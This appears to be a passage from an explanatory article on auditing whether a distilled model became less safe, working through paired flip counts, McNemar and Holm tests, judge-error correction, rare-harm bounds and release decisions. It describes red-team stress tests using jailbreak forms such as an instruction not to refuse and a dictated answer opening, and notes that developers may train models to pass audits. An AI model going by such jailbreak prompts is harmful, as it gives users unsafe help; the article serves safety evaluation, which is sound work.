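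### Discovery

The first test gives these results:

| | Harmful flips | Repairing flips |
|---|---|---|
| Base student, run again | 20 | 20 |
| Student A, all 12 groups | 45 | 45 |
| Student A, fraud in Swahili | 14 | 2 |
| Student A, the other 11 groups | 31 | 43 |

The base student and student A each gave 60 unsafe answers to the 1,200 prompts. The upper end of the confidence interval for the overall rise is only 1.3 points, so A would have passed an audit that checked only the average. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 30 to 33 out of 600.

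But A has 45 harmful flips, compared with 20 when the base student ran again. Distillation therefore seems to have added about 25 harmful flips to those expected by chance, or about 2% of the prompts.

Fraud in Swahili stands out, with unsafe answers rising from 5 to 17. The exact version of McNemar's test asks how often 16 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 2. There is one way to get no heads, 16 ways to get one and 120 ways to get two, and doubling covers the opposite split:

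p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 0.00418.

The Bonferroni limit for 12 groups is 0.05 / 12, or 0.00417, so the result narrowly misses it. The result also fails Holm's method, which starts with the same limit. A one-sided test for harm would have given a p-value of 0.0021 and passed, but the company can't switch to it after seeing the results.

The near miss makes no practical difference because the plan uses this stage only to choose groups for retesting, and any group with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 goes forward. The Bonferroni limit would be a poor filter because a group needs at least nine flips to meet it, even if they all go in the same direction, and the other 11 groups averaged fewer than seven.

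### Confirmation

Native speakers now write 400 new fraud requests in Swahili without seeing which earlier ones failed. If they had seen the failures, they might have written more requests like them, and the results would no longer represent the whole group.

On the new prompts, student A has 31 harmful flips and 12 repairing flips. McNemar's statistic is

(31 − 12)² / (31 + 12) = 8.4,

and the exact p-value is 0.0054. Only one group went forward, so there is only one test and nothing to correct for. Chance is an unlikely explanation.

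However, the harm is much smaller than it first looked. In discovery, the net harm was 12 per 100 prompts (14 minus 2). In confirmation, it was 19 per 400, or 4.75 per 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 7.9. The first estimate was probably too high because the company picked this group for having the worst result of the 12 groups. Combining both sets of prompts would give 6.2 per 100, but would still include some of that overestimate.

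The company was also lucky to find the problem. If the confirmation rates are the true rates, a test with 100 prompts would meet the Bonferroni limit less than 5% of the time and the looser limit of 0.05 about 20% of the time. With 400 prompts, it would meet the looser limit nearly 80% of the time. The 11 groups that nobody retested could easily include another harm of this size.

Students B and C also got worse on the 400 prompts, with 28 harmful and 13 repairing flips for B and 33 harmful and 11 repairing flips for C, so choosing a different seed wouldn't solve the problem. If chance flips are as common here as in the first test, about seven of A's 31 harmful flips are noise. The company therefore reruns those prompts before looking for the cause.

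### Searching many groups at once

Prompts also differ in length, topic and style of jailbreak, and an auditor who combines such properties soon has hundreds of groups. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed a procedure called JANUS for testing long lists of properties. It works like this:

1. Split the test examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, compare the model's error rate on discovery examples with and without it.
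3. Shuffle the property labels among the examples and compare again, to see how large a difference chance can produce.
4. Use the shuffled results to set a threshold, and take the properties that exceed it to the holdout set.
5. Report a property only if the difference there points the same way and is at least 10 points.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes by looking things up in linked tables. It got 65% of the questions wrong when they needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong when they didn't. That gap was 67 points in the discovery set and 48 in the holdout set. JANUS confirmed six patterns, and the three that were largest in the discovery set all shrank in the holdout set, much as the company's estimate did.

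Simpler methods did at least as well as JANUS. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits in which no real pattern existed. With the same holdout check, JANUS wrongly confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of them, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method did so in 1.4% to 1.6%. Without the check, the figures were 9.9% to 23.0% for JANUS and 4.6% to 6.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

Small samples were a bigger problem than the choice of method. With 55 to 80 examples in the discovery set, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point gap in less than 10% of simulations. The gap had to be at least 36 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of simulations.

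These experiments looked for errors in one model. An auditor looking for damage from distillation could score each harmful flip as +1, each repairing flip as −1 and every other prompt as 0, then compare average scores instead of error rates.

Statisticians who check algorithms for unfair treatment of social groups have similar tools. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which groups to flag. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) separates certifying that a group exceeds an agreed tolerance from screening for groups that might exceed it. It tests both in simulations with a total of 1,000 observations across 26 groups, and treats flags based on the screening scores as exploratory. The company's discovery stage is also a screen, and only the confirmation stage supports a firm claim.

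### Judge errors and repeated requests

Some of the 43 flips in the confirmation set may be the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a sample of answers that people have labeled too. The company can then solve the formula given earlier for the true unsafe-answer rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

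Suppose the judge catches 85% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The measured rates on the 400 prompts were 5.5% before distillation and 10.25% after, so the true rates would be about 4.2% and 9.9%, a rise of 5.7 points instead of 4.75. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the result. With this judge, a 5% limit on the true rate becomes a 6.15% limit on the measured rate (2% + 0.83 × 5%).

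Both corrections are misleading if the judge's error rates differ between the two students, as they may if distillation changed the style of A's answers. The company should therefore estimate these rates separately for each student, using reviewers who don't know which student wrote which answer.

Such a review can change the result considerably. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa et al., 2026) audited a way of making models run faster. For two of the models, human reviewers labeled both answers to every prompt that flipped under one kind of jailbreak. By the judge's labels, the unsafe-answer rate had risen by 18.4 and 6.6 points. Counting only the answers that reviewers labeled clearly harmful reduced those rises to 13.6 and 2.5 points, and the smaller one was no longer significant. Much of the difference came from answers that gave partial help, which the judge usually counted as harmful.

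Besides the flips, the reviewers should read a random sample of the other answers, because the judge misses flips when it labels unsafe answers safe. The reviewers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. An auditor who knows how often the reviewers are wrong can correct for this, but only if their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

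The p-value of 0.0054 also depends on having 400 separate requests. Suppose the company had instead written 100 requests and paraphrased each one to get four versions. If changes in two versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1.9 and the p-value would be about 0.03. With a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.06.

As described earlier for translated prompts, the remedy is to resample whole requests. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics paper, ran each test scene three times and resampled whole scenes. All versions of a request, including translations, should also stay together in either the discovery set or the confirmation set.

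### Harms too rare to show up

Student A gave no unsafe answers to the 400 weapons prompts in the discovery set, but its true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the rate, a method called the rule of three.

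| Prompts without a failure | Unsafe-answer rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By the rule of three, A's rate for weapons could be as high as 0.75% over the four languages together and 3% in any one of them. Blagojevich and Sunderland used a slightly stricter version of the rule when a restart changed none of 2,400 decisions, and their upper limit was 0.15% instead of 0.125%.

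The limit assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches only 85% of unsafe answers, the company has to divide each limit by 0.85. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and repeating one prompt 3,000 times would reveal little about any other prompt.

Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high for a severe harm. Someone who tried 1,000 different requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The company would do better to look for failures this rare by having experts attack the model. These attacks wouldn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, but one successful attack is enough to stop the release under the company's plan.

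### The decision

The rise in fraud in Swahili is 4.75 points, and the upper end of its one-sided interval is 7.4. What the company does next depends on how serious the new unsafe answers are. The same counts would lead to different decisions for different harms:

| The new unsafe answers contain | Compared with the plan | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Crude insults | 7.4 is below 10 | Ship, and publish the result |
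| Usable help with fraud | 7.4 is above 3 | Repair, and restrict use in the meantime |
| Working instructions for a weapon | Over the limit after one answer | Retrain |

The company repairs the student by collecting safe answers to many new Swahili fraud requests that are not in its tests, then training the student further on them. Until the repaired student passes, the company can give Swahili speakers the base student. This works only because the company runs the model on its own server. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can make them use a different one for Swahili.

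Retraining means starting again from the base student with different data. It makes sense for the most serious harms because a repair targets failures already found, and a student that has produced one set of weapon instructions may produce others.

Somebody has to read the answers to judge their severity, because the group's name doesn't show how harmful each answer is. A request about fraud can get a vague remark or a complete script for deceiving a bank's customers. Pan and colleagues had their judge rate severity on four levels, from weak reasoning with no harmful content to slurs, threats and graphic stereotypes. They used the levels to decide how often to repeat each example during repair, but a developer could use similar levels to decide whether to release a model.

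After the repair, the company tests the student on 400 new fraud requests and finds 15 harmful flips and 13 repairing ones compared with the base student. The rise is 0.5 points, and the upper end of the interval is 2.7, just below the limit of 3. With only 100 prompts and the same rates, the upper end would have been 4.9 and the student would have failed. The company also repeats the tests for the other 11 groups and for harmless prompts, since training on more refusals may have changed those answers.

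### Published audits that come close

No published audit of safety distillation appears to combine paired prompts, repeated runs and corrected subgroup tests. In the distillation experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues had no paired labels, and Pan and colleagues used only one explanation per question from each model. Tang and Yen repeated the training and used corrected paired tests, but they compared students of different teachers on a whole benchmark and did not look for groups that got worse.

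Outside safety, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports a paired audit of a student model distilled to answer medical questions. The student got more of the 1,273 test questions right, but the share of its reasoning steps that a judge flagged as faulty rose by an average of 16.1 percentage points per question.

The audit by Potraghloo and colleagues comes closest to the full design, although it does not involve distillation. Some language models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Using even fewer experts per token makes the model faster, and developers usually check only that it stays accurate.

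The researchers gave seven such models 472 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with an instruction not to refuse, and with a dictated opening for the answer. They compared the full and reduced versions of each model prompt by prompt, and applied Holm's correction to the 21 tests. They also ran each full model four more times with the prompts in a different order. The unsafe-answer rate never changed by more than 2.75 points between runs.

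With about a quarter of its active experts removed, Qwen1.5-MoE answered 65.0% of the requests unsafely when told not to refuse, up from 46.6%. There were 101 harmful flips and about 14 repairing ones, compared with 9 and 11 between two runs of the full model. The pruned model's score on a standard knowledge test fell by less than two points, and its unsafe-answer rate on the plain requests didn't change.

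The researchers then developed a fix that runs all the experts at the start of each answer. They tested it on 889 new requests, using an analysis set in advance. With the fix, two of the three affected models met a limit of three points above the full model's rate. The third missed it because, although its rise was 2.6 points, its confidence interval extended past the limit.

This audit leaves gaps that a distillation audit would need to fill. It groups results by model and form of prompt, not by language or kind of harm. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose their main tests and one of their margins after running the first two models.

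### What to publish

Wang proposed a short reporting format in April 2026, the Distillation Loss Statement, which has eight items. The company might fill it in like this for student A before the repair:

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Customer service in four languages, on the company's own server |
| Primary metric | Share of customer questions answered correctly |
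| Critical capabilities beyond that metric | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
| Preservation targets | None in training; refusals checked only by testing |
| Stress distributions | 1,200 harmful prompts in 12 groups, 600 harmless ones that look risky, and 400 new prompts for one group |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | 4.75 more unsafe answers per 100 fraud requests in Swahili; long conversations not tested |
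| Accepted losses or intended differences | None accepted for fraud |
| Deployment implication | No release in Swahili until a repaired student passes |

Wang sets no universal limits on loss, because a loss that is acceptable in a creative-writing tool may be unacceptable in a medical assistant. The format is for reporting what the student lost compared with its teacher. The company's figures compare the student with the base student instead, and the company has to state this.

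A statement like this is only a summary, and readers can't check the counts behind it. A table with one row for each prompt would let them do so. Four of its rows might look like this:

| Prompt | Group | Base, run 1 | Base, run 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | Fraud, Swahili | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 431 | Fraud, Swahili | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
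| 455 | Fraud, Swahili | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| 977 | Harassment, Hindi | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

All three fraud prompts are harmful flips for student A. The distillation method probably caused the flip on prompt 412, since all three students fail there. On prompt 431, the base student also gave an unsafe answer when rerun, so chance is a likely explanation. The flip on prompt 455 could be due to chance or a fault in A's training run, and rerunning A would help tell which.

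Readers could also use the full table to group the examples differently, give more weight to severe harms or resample related requests together. To support this, the table needs columns for the severity of the harm in each answer, any human label and the original request behind each paraphrase.

### Cost, leaks and training to the test

Computing isn't the main expense of this audit, even for a small developer. The company needs about 9,000 answers up to the confirmation stage, and Potraghloo and colleagues report that generating and judging answers to 1,416 requests takes minutes on one graphics processor. Extra training runs needn't be expensive either. Pan and colleagues needed about four hours on one processor for all the training of an 8-billion-parameter student, including the repair.

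The human work costs more, because somebody has to write 2,200 prompts in four languages and read several hundred answers. A developer with less money could use public prompts for discovery and pay only for new ones in the confirmation stage. Wang accepts that a student model with a narrow, low-risk task may need only a short statement.

Testing only the prompts that look most likely to flip would also save money, but the auditor could miss many of the flips. The margin between two scores predicted flips well in quantized reward models. However, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs of answers that go from right to wrong when a developer updates a model, and found no universal one.

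Published prompts may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then refuse those prompts without being any safer on others. The company can avoid this by keeping the text of its confirmation prompts private and publishing only their numbers, groups and labels. Potraghloo and colleagues plan to release labels, scores and digital fingerprints of the answers, but to share the answers themselves only with researchers who ask, since many contain harmful instructions. If the prompts are private, outsiders can't judge their quality unless an independent evaluator holds a copy.

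Developers may also train their models to pass the audit. This makes a student safer if it learns to refuse fraud requests it has never seen. It is a problem when the training uses the test's own prompts, as the repair by Pan and colleagues did, or covers only the groups in the test.

New prompts solve most of this problem, but a developer can still keep testing students until one passes by luck. If a student's true rise is exactly at the limit, it has about a 5% chance of passing each test. With ten such students, each tested on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The company should publish how many students it tested, including those that failed.
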